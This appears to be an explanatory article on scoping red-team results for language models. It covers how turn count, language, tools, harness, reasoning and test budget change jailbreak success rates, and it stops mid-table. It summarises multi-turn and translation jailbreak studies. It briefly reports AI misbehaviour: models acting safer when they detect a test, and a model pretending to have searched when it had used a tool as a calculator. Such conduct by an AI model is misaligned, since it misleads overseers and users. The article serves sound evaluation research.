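# Stating the deployment conditions that a language model red-team result covers

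## What does a red-team result claim, and under which conditions?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, usually with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The US military used the term from the 1960s, when a "red team" played the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the United States, and computer security later adopted it. A red team for a language model tries to make the model do what its developer says it should not do, such as write abuse, leak private data or help someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) defines red teaming broadly as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The forum is an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

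The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compares red-teaming to a bank hiring a team to break into its vault. If the team succeeds, the bank has learned of a weakness. If the team fails, the bank has some evidence that its defences work against burglars equipped like that team. What the team tests depends on its equipment, such as lockpicks and rope for the building or personnel files for the staff.

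A red-team claim is a statement about a model's safety based on deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Some of these claims need little context. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that much red teaming serves as an existence proof, where finding an example of bad behaviour is valuable whether or not anyone counts how often it occurs. A clean result, meaning one with no failures or so few that someone offers it as evidence of safety, needs more context because its meaning depends on who attacked the model, with what, and how they decided that an attack had failed.

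### Who attacks

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, describes three kinds of team found in the public record. Some developers handpick subject experts. Others recruit a crowd, either from a platform for paid online work or at a live event. The third kind consists of language models that researchers have prompted or trained to attack.

The early red-team exercises that the Frontier Model Forum describes show how much conditions can differ. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to probe GPT-4. Google DeepMind had one language model write questions for another, Gopher, and collected about 500,000 opening questions that drew offensive replies. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, taught them how to get past the model's refusals, and gave them an interface without the monitoring and enforcement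 tools used on its public products.

Microsoft red-teamed GPT-4 in two rounds. First, more than 20 in-house specialists probed the raw model, without added protections from Microsoft. Later, more than 50 specialists probed Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use the model, with protections in place. They started from the first round's list of risks and still found new ones. "Specialists red-teamed GPT-4" would accurately describe both rounds, although the two groups tested different systems.

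### How testers count failures

A harmful goal is something the tester wants from the model and the developer does not want it to give. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. An attempt is one complete try at one harmful goal, however many turns it takes. A campaign is a series of attempts in which the tester learns from earlier ones. The trial unit is whatever the tester counts as one independent test, and it may be a prompt, an attempt or a campaign. The choice matters because if ten people make fifty attempts each and adjust their approach as they go, they run only ten campaigns, and their 500 attempts are not independent of one another.

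A judge then decides whether an attempt succeeded. The judge can be a human rater, a program that searches replies for refusal phrases, or another language model with written scoring instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for, which is roughly what an expert would decide after comparing the reply with the developer's policy.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the replies are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods on 50 harmful requests against three small models that anyone can download. For one method, a judge that only checked for missing refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while a language-model judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the replies,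 all from one model, and found that 31 restated the request without answering it. The study is small, and the researchers claim no statistical significance. They also warn that disagreement between judges does not by itself show which one is wrong. Still, a reader who saw only one of the two percentages would not know how much the result depends on the judge.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour under a stated scoring rule. With one attempt per goal the calculation is simple: 3 successes in 50 attempts give 6%. Many published rates use a different calculation, however, in which the tester may collect up to K responses for each goal:

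rate = (goals with at least one success among up to K responses) ÷ (all goals)

This is a share of goals, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading. The share depends strongly on K, the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1%, that is 1% with one try, about 60% with 90 tries and 98% with 392.

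The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison, examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one attack method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first method was scored on 392 responses per goal and the second on only one, so the comparison could not show which method was better. Nguyen and colleagues note that the formula may not hold for attackers who adapt between tries or for goals that differ in difficulty.

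Judges also make mistakes at different rates on different systems. If a judge detects a share t of true successes and wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, a true one-try success rate of a produces an expected measured rate of t × a + f × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. For a clean result, missed successes are the main worry. A judge that misses four in ten successes and never raises a false alarm turns a true rate of 5% into a measured rate of 3%.

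Developers usually publish their results in a system card, which accompanies a model and describes its testing and safeguards. For example, OpenAI summarised its 41 experts' findings in the GPT-4 System Card. Outside evaluators issue their own reports, and academic groups publish papers and leaderboards. According to CSET, summary numbers such as the attack success rate are a main feature of most of these reports. These numbers make systems easier to compare, but they don't show how much individual prompts and replies vary.

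### The conditions that can differ between test and use

A deployment condition is a feature of real use that can change a red-team result. Nine come up repeatedly. In each of the table's invented examples, the test differs from the use it is meant to inform.

| Condition | Meaning | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction length | How many turns an exchange runs | Testers stop after one turn; a customer talks to a support assistant for eighty |
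| Modality | Whether people and model exchange text, images, audio or video | Testers type; users send photographs of documents |
| Language | The languages in which people write or speak to the model | Testers write in English; a third of users write in Portuguese |
| Tool access | What the model can do besides reply, such as search the web | Testers use a plain chat window; the product can read and send email |
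| Harness | The software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries | Testers query the model directly; a coding product feeds it files and reruns failed steps |
| Reasoning setting | How much intermediate work the model does before it answers | Testers choose the highest setting; a product uses the lowest to save money |
| Safeguard configuration | Which filters, monitors and account controls are active around the model | Testers face an output filter; one business customer's version has none |
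| Test budget | The turns, tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), attempts, time and money allowed to the tester | Testers have an afternoon; a determined attacker has months |
| User population | Whose use the testers imitate | Testers play expert criminals; many real users are teenagers |

Unlike the other conditions, the test budget has no direct equivalent in deployment. The closest counterpart is the amount of effort attackers can put in, or the total number of attempts that many ordinary users will make.

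Here, "harness" means the software in which the model runs, also commonly called scaffolding. CSET uses the word for the software with which testers run an evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI evaluators, lists scaffolding design among the extra considerations for testing agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps. The document does not cover red-team testing.

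Testers fix many of these conditions when they write a threat model. CSET describes a threat model as an account of the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including the people involved. It determines which tests are in scope and what counts as harm. In one CSET example, an office assistant can read and send a company's email. A tool that checks whether outsiders can trick the assistant into leaking data does not fully cover the risk that the assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own while working for a well-meaning user. Testers' choice of software narrows the test further. A tool that runs a fixed list of prompts is quick and convenient but may be unable to assess how a model behaves over several turns.

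### One result, reported twice

Both of the following reports are invented, and they describe the same test.

Invented report A: "No harmful outputs were found."

Invented report B reads, "Twelve testers, playing members of the public without specialist training, worked for five hours each. Together they made 600 attempts, ten at each of 60 harmful goals, with at most ten turns per attempt. They typed in English. The model ran in our chat application at the default reasoning setting, with web search and no other tools. Input and output filters were on, and we suspended account bans. A language-model judge, which agreed with human raters on 96 of 100 sample transcripts, scored no attempt as a success. We did not test images, audio, other languages or access through the programming interface."

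Suppose a hospital wants to build the model into its own software through the programming interface. Report B states that the result does not cover this case, while report A would let the hospital assume that it does. Report B also states that the filters were on, so the result applies to the model and the filters together and does not show how the model would behave alone. Readers can work out from report B that the testers had about six minutes per attempt and that, if the testers learned as they went, the 600 attempts amount to twelve campaigns. Report B also gives a figure that helps readers assess the judge's reliability, though they would still need to know whether the four disagreements were missed successes.

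A scope statement lists which deployment conditions a red-team result covers and which it does not. Report B has one, and its last sentence gives the conditions left out. Readers can still apply the result more widely, but they then need a linking assumption, which is a stated reason for expecting a result under test conditions to hold under deployment conditions. For example, the developer in report B might argue that its filters check each message separately, so a fifty-turn conversation offers no way past them that a ten-turn conversation did not. That argument may be wrong, but an outsider could test it. An outsider reading report A would not know that such an argument was needed.

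### Model cards and the first survey of practice

Calls to state the conditions a result covers predate the red teaming of chatbots. Two works set out much of the early thinking. Later sections examine what developers, evaluators and lawmakers have done since.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record, called a model card. They noted that electronic components have datasheets describing how they perform under different test conditions, and that machine learning had nothing comparable. A model card would list the model's intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses (for example, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens"), and report its performance across different groups of people, instruments and environments.

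One prompt in the template from "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is close to a request for a scope statement. The developer lists the relevant factors, which could foreseeably affect performance, and the evaluation factors, for which the card reports results, and then answers the question "If the relevant factors and evaluation factors are different, why?" The sample card for a smile-detection program lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant. It reports results for gender and age only, and explains that the public dataset had no labels for the rest.

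Mitchell and colleagues were thinking mainly of narrow programs of this sort, and they mentioned adversarial testing only as a separate tool that could complement the card. They conceded that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. *EvalCards* (2025) adds that the template has a gap for today's general-purpose models, because it has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. That paper and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) propose newer formats.

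Red teaming was already standard in company announcements and government policy when Feffer and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024. They examined six public exercises and 104 research papers, and found that practice varied in its purpose (which was often vague), the artifact tested, the setting, and what the organisers reported and did afterwards. Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the expert exercises ran for six to seven months before release. Testers with little time tended to return to areas where harmful output was easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. The survey could cover only what companies had disclosed, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that more went on in private.

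Reporting was also uneven. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the six exercises. One organiser released all 38,961 attacks, and none gave complete costs. Feffer and colleagues asked that reports at least state the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer changed as a result, and which other evaluations the developer had run. They also wanted reports to name significant risk areas that the testers knowingly did not test.

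Their longer list of questions for red teams covers several of the conditions in the table above, including the model version tested, the guardrails in place, and whether the testers' resources realistically match those of the adversary. It has no questions about the number of turns in an exchange, the languages the testers worked in, or the tools available to the model.

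## Why can a clean result not be interpreted without its conditions?

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) attributes a failure rate jointly to the model, the elicitation procedure (how testers try to draw out harmful behaviour), the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol (which prompts testers use and how many replies they collect). Testers can therefore get a different failure rate from the same model by changing any of the other four.

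In the earlier example, the wide gap between the two judges came from the scoring rule alone. Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of replies. They sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from Meta. When they collected one reply per request, their language-model judge counted no successes. With 100 replies per request at the same settings, it counted a success for half of the requests. The true figure may be lower, because some of the replies were incoherent or off-topic and the researchers had not established the judge's accuracy. Even so, a tester who stopped after one reply per request would have reported a clean result.

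The procedure also determines how much a clean result is worth as evidence. Kaur uses two probabilities to show this. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign draws harmful behaviour out of an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so with an acceptably safe one. A clean campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

With Kaur's illustrative values of q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the factor is about 0.11, a ninefold shift towards safety. If q₀ is instead 0.85, the factor is only 0.67. If both are 0.9, the factor is 1 and the clean campaign is no evidence either way.

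A skilled team may have a high probability of detecting a failure (q₁) in the conditions it tests, but a q₁ near zero for a failure that appears only in conditions it never tries. Testers can estimate q₁ by running their procedure on a reference model known to have the harmful capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the resulting detection rate.

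### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a distinction from medical statistics. If 65% of the patients who take a new drug in a trial are alive three years later, that figure is an estimate. Doctors want to know the survival rate in the wider population of patients, which statisticians call the estimand. An attack success rate is likewise an estimate, and its estimand is what Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. To define it, someone has to specify a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

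- **s**, the success criteria, which determine whether a reply to a given goal counts as undesirable behaviour
- **D**, the goal distribution, which describes the harmful goals of interest and how often each one comes up
- **C**, the conditions, meaning the constraints, resources, information and other factors that govern the attack.

For one reply per goal, the attack success probability is

α = Pr[s(reply, goal) = 1], where the goal comes from D and the attack runs under C

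Testers cannot observe α directly, so they estimate it using a list of prompts in place of D and a judge in place of s. Most of the deployment conditions in the earlier table, such as interaction length and tool access, belong in C, while the user population also affects D. A clean result is therefore an estimate of zero for one particular α, and readers cannot tell which α if the report omits D and C.

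A meaningful comparison of two rates has two requirements. One is what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the underlying quantities would support the conclusion. Comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate would not show which drug works better, however many patients took part. Two developers' reports of zero failures may be no more comparable if one developer allowed a single turn and the other allowed fifty.

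The other requirement is measurement validity: each rate must accurately estimate its own quantity. Poorly chosen goals can undermine it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead to a breach of OpenAI's usage policy if the model complied. The judge errors described earlier can also undermine validity. In another published comparison that they cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two Anthropic models, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% and 36%.

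Comparing two systems on the same test can still be unfair, because a developer may have trained the newer one on the test's prompts. A fair comparison can also use tests that differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where evaluators need a single definition but different procedures for English and French.

### From the test distribution to deployment

A hospital or regulator reading a clean result usually wants to know the failure rate in deployment, which nobody has measured. Kaur gives a short counterexample showing that the test alone cannot determine this rate.

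Let Q be the distribution of interactions in the test and P the distribution in deployment. Let h(x) equal 1 if interaction x produces harmful behaviour and 0 if it does not. The failure rate in the test is then the average of h under Q, written E_Q[h], and the failure rate in deployment is E_P[h]. Zero failures in n interactions from Q limit how high E_Q[h] is likely to be. They place no upper limit on E_P[h]. To see why, suppose that the model fails in every interaction within some region A and nowhere else. Then

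E_Q[h] = Q(A) and E_P[h] = P(A)

Q(A) can be arbitrarily close to 0 while P(A) is close to 1. A larger sample from Q makes the estimate of Q(A) more precise, but it gives no information about P(A) unless some assumption links the two distributions.

An invented example with two conditions puts numbers on this. Suppose that a model fails in 0.01% of harmful attempts that last ten turns or fewer, and in 5% of longer ones. Testers make 600 independent attempts, all of them short. They can expect 0.06 failures, and they have about a 94% chance of a clean result. If 20% of the harmful attempts in deployment are long, the failure rate there is

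0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1%

Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of short attempts and 5% of long ones, and a red team makes 600 attempts, all short. If 20% of attempts in deployment are long, the overall failure rate is about 1%, which is about a hundred times the rate in the tested condition. If 95% are long, the rate is about 4.75%. Including a few long attempts in the test would not help much. If 6 of the 600 were long, the chance of a clean result would still be about 69%.

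Even a modest assumption linking the test to deployment lets a reader put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a reader knows that 80% of harmful attempts in deployment will last ten turns or fewer, and has grounds to believe that the model will fail on those attempts at the tested rate of 0.01%. The overall failure rate then cannot exceed about 20%, even if every longer attempt succeeds. This limit is weak, but the reader could not calculate it without knowing that the testers stopped at ten turns.

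Kaur also measured how much common test prompts differ from real use. The study compared AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. It converted the text into numbers in two standard ways, one based on the words and word pairs in each message and the other on a neural network's representation of the sentence.

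| Average similarity | Word-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real messages | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts therefore resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled real messages. This is a reason to doubt that P and Q are alike, but the evidence is limited. Prompts that researchers collect for one purpose tend to resemble each other, and prompts with different wording may still have the same failure rate. On two other measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real messages (0.014 to 0.020).

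Kaur cautions that ordinary chat differs from attack traffic. Deliberate misuse makes up only part of a model's use, so a benchmark could be unlike everyday conversation but still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

### Does refusal training carry over?

A clean result on one set of prompts is compatible with both of the kinds of safety that Kaur distinguishes: behavioural safety, where a model refuses particular formulations, and structural safety, where it avoids the harm however someone asks. If training a model to refuse harmful requests has taught it to recognise harm in general, the counterexample is too pessimistic, and a test in one condition should be informative about others. The clean result alone doesn't show whether the model has learned this.

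Some evidence supports the developer's reply. *CHASE* (2026) reports that training a model against one set of automatically discovered attacks made it more robust to other families of attack. The trained model also refused some harmless requests framed as fiction, role play or games.

Evidence from translation is mixed. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) translated 200 HarmBench requests for a dataset covering 60 languages. A language-model judge scored the replies of several open models, five of which appear below.

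| Model | Attack success rate, original English | Average, translated variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B-IT | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 13.0% | 5.3% |

Refusal carried over well to translated requests for GPT-OSS and Qwen, and Llama did better in translation than in English. Three models had the same clean result in English, but their rates in translation ranged from 0.4% to 13.7%. A reader with only the English results could not have told them apart. The translated variants also replaced some key terms in each request, so language may not explain the whole difference.

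Refusal seems to carry over less well from chat to tool use. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests each, first as plain chat and then in matched versions with tools, such as one for placing trades. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. The model with the lowest figure rarely used its tools at all, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

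The tool versions in that study named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the condition. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) kept the requests and the model fixed and changed only the surrounding text, adding an agent role, tool descriptions and instructions for using the tools. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 58% to 3%. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that refusals also fell in models that handle images, and advises developers to test such models with tools rather than assume that their refusals will carry over.

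Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and identified a pattern of activity associated with refusal. Weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models. When they restored the activity to its level in chat, 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools rather than because it made safer calls. Chat and tool use therefore seem to share part of a refusal mechanism, which would explain why refusals sometimes, but not reliably, carry over from chat to tool use.

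### What would justify a linking assumption

These results count against a general assumption that refusal carries over, but a narrower assumption about one model and one change of condition could still be justified. The most direct support would be a matched test, in which testers try the same goals on the same model in both conditions, using a judge they have checked in both. Testers cannot cover every language or tool this way, but they can hold some back, predict the results from the ones they have tested, and then test those predictions. A record of successful predictions would justify some confidence about similar untested conditions.

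*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of such a record for ordinary use. The OpenAI researchers took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the predictions with the rates in real use after release. They fixed the predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real-use figures, but analysed the other releases retrospectively.

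Across three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The researchers also compared their simulation with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of disallowed content whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is little better than chance. Results on the difficult prompts were therefore a poor guide to trends in ordinary use.

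The simulation also underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. On average, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as its predecessor worked at least as well as the simulation. Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the test software and the live product, not to changes in what users asked. They estimate that if the software had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

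A model may also detect that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, it will look safer than it is, even when the test requests match those in deployment.

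This evidence does not extend to determined attackers. The study of ChatGPT traffic excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. They also warn against relying on the method when a model gains substantially new abilities to act.

If no evidence supports the link, a developer can still make a narrower claim. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) recommend this for AI systems that make judgments about people. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, they write that institutions should restrict the permitted use, gather more evidence or withdraw the claim. The developer in invented report B could likewise claim only what its scope statement covers, and the hospital would then have to test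 the version it plans to build.

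## How far do results move when one condition changes?

If the hospital runs its own test, its result may be close to the developer's or very different. Published comparisons give some idea of the range, but few of them hold every other condition fixed, so a reported change often includes the effect of other differences between the tests.

### Interaction length

The largest recent comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, or 30,090 in all. In the multi-turn tests, attackers could adapt to the model's replies and made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. All the tests ran without the content filters or custom instructions that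 a finished product might add.

| Model | Attack success rate, single-turn | Attack success rate, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models. Five of the eight did worse in multi-turn tests, and the other three, all Amazon Nova models, did better. The ranking also changed. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, but about a third of the single-turn prompts worked on it, which put it far behind Claude Opus 4.5 in single-turn tests.

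The Nova results probably arose because the single-turn and multi-turn parts of the study used different material. Length alone is unlikely to explain them, since an attacker with several turns can always open with whatever would have worked in one, so extra turns should not make a model harder to attack. Cisco's team deliberately included single-turn prompts with high success rates, and it sorted the single-turn and multi-turn attacks into different categories instead of testing the same goals at both lengths. The study is therefore good evidence that a single-turn result is a poor guide to a multi-turn one, but it cannot show how much of each gap comes from the number of turns.

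The choice of trial unit also affects how precise the multi-turn rates are. Cisco counted every attack as a trial, and conversations contained 4.8 attacks on average. If the attacks were split evenly, each model faced about 466 of them, and GPT-5.4's rate has a margin of error of about ±4 points. If attacks in the same conversation always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample would be about 97 conversations and the margin about ±9 points. With that wider margin, GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would still be clearly above its single-turn rate, but the order of the seven models that scored between 11% and 17% could largely reflect chance.

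*MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of length because it compared multi-turn conversations with single-turn prompts written for the same harmful goals. The multi-turn conversations succeeded more often on the first attempt, and success rose with the number of turns. However, a separate program wrote the single-turn prompts, so they may also have differed in quality.

An average increase can also come from a small part of a test. *APort Vault* (2026) measured how often attackers could get a model to make forbidden payments. Across six categories of attack at three difficulty levels, single-turn attacks produced 10 such payments in 36,637 tries, and multi-turn attacks produced 130 in 34,913, a rate about 14 times as high. One category accounted for 112 of the 130. Without that category, the multi-turn rate is about twice the single-turn rate, based on only 18 and 9 payments.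 The researchers traced the 112 payments to a cluster of similar sessions and recommend reporting results by type of attack. They caution that their data covers a single domain.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack models protected by published defences, using harmful goals from HarmBench. The human testers, working over several turns, succeeded more than 70% of the time, while earlier tests of these defences with automated single-turn attacks had reported success rates below 10%. Both the type of attacker and the number of turns changed, so the comparison does not separate their effects. The defences are also now at least two years old.

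Safeguards can weaken in long conversations even when nobody is attacking them. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The post included no failure rates and no estimate of how long a conversation had to be before the problem appeared.

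OpenAI has since said that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The post gave no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and in the first case four in ten responses would still be unsafe. OpenAI also made these measurements itself, on conversations that it designed to be difficult.

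### Reasoning setting

Cisco ran the same evaluation on Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on. Cisco's report shows that turning reasoning on lowered the multi-turn attack success rate from 88.30% to 43.47% and the single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* correctly reported that reasoning cut the multi-turn rate roughly in half, while Infosecurity Magazine wrongly reported that it made Grok much more vulnerable.

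This comparison is cleaner than Cisco's comparison of turn counts because the underlying model and the evaluation stayed the same. But it covers only one model, and other studies have found that reasoning can make a model less safe.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) sent 2,000 harmful requests to several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers at every size, with the biggest increase in the largest model. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,128 harmful requests and found that reasoning made mid-sized models safer but made larger ones more likely to give answers that someone could act on. Both studies included Qwen3 models, so a difference between developers does not explain the disagreement. The studies used different requests and scoring rules, and either could be responsible.

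Reasoning may also change how cautious a model is overall without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested four open models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse. The decision to comply or refuse was the same with and without reasoning for between 70% and 97% of prompts. On the rest, three models shifted towards complying too readily, and one, GPT-OSS-20B, shifted towards refusing. No model consistently improved on both kinds of request. Cisco measured only attack success, not whether Grok also refused more harmless requests with reasoning on.

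### Test budget

Much of the evidence on test budgets comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models. Some of its tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a long sequence of steps. In one such test, cited in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

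These tests are expensive, so samples are small. In one set of cyber range results, AISI averaged 10 to 15 runs per model up to 10 million tokens, but only five per model up to 100 million tokens.

The effect of a larger token budget depends on the task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of shorter cyber exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

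Newer models also gained more from larger token budgets than older ones did. AISI estimated the length of cyber task that a model could complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled human would need. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million.

These figures measure what a model can do when it attempts a task. They don't directly measure how easily an attacker can get past its refusals or filters. They matter for claims that a model is safe because it cannot carry out a dangerous task. If a model fails with 10 million tokens but would have succeeded with 50 million, the clean result is due to the testers' token limit.

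Budgets also change the results of safeguard tests. *MT-JailBench* (2026) ran a set of multi-turn attack methods twice, first with their original settings, which allowed up to 50 interactions, and then with a limit of 10 for every method. The smaller budget reduced some methods' effectiveness much more than others'. A tester who stopped one of these budget-sensitive methods at 10 interactions could report no failures when the same method would have found some with 50.

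### Harness

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long interaction as it grows. A harness without compaction would therefore understate what the model can do. Like AISI's budget results, these results measure capability. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report both the harness and the budget.

For safeguards, the best evidence concerns the system prompt, the part of the harness that contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as pharmacy and finance. They kept the scenarios the same and changed only the last lines of the system prompt. One version told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, another encouraged it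 to call tools freely, and a neutral version added neither instruction. After removing errors and duplicates, they had 17,420 runs. The table shows results for three of the models on the adversarial scenarios.

| Model | No forbidden tool call attempted: neutral prompt | Prompt stressing safety | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
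| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

The gap between a model's best and worst prompts ranged from 21 points for Claude to 57 for GPT-5.2. Five of the six models were least safe with the prompt that encouraged tool use. The sixth, DeepSeek, was safest with that prompt, apparently because it used its tools less. Its average fell from 3.4 tool calls per run under the neutral prompt to 1.8, and the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%.

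Claude's high score has a similar explanation. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 24% of them. A product might lose much of the protection Claude showed across all runs if users expect the model to act and the developer tunes it to do so.

### Tool access

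The comparisons in the previous section suggested that refusals often weaken when a model moves from chat to tool use, but the models usually received new instructions along with the tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated these changes by giving eight open models the same harmful requests under several conditions. They averaged the results over three wordings of the instructions. One condition was plain chat. In another, the model could see the relevant tools but was told to answer in words. In a third, it had the tools and was told to use them.

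| Model | Refusal rate, plain chat | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

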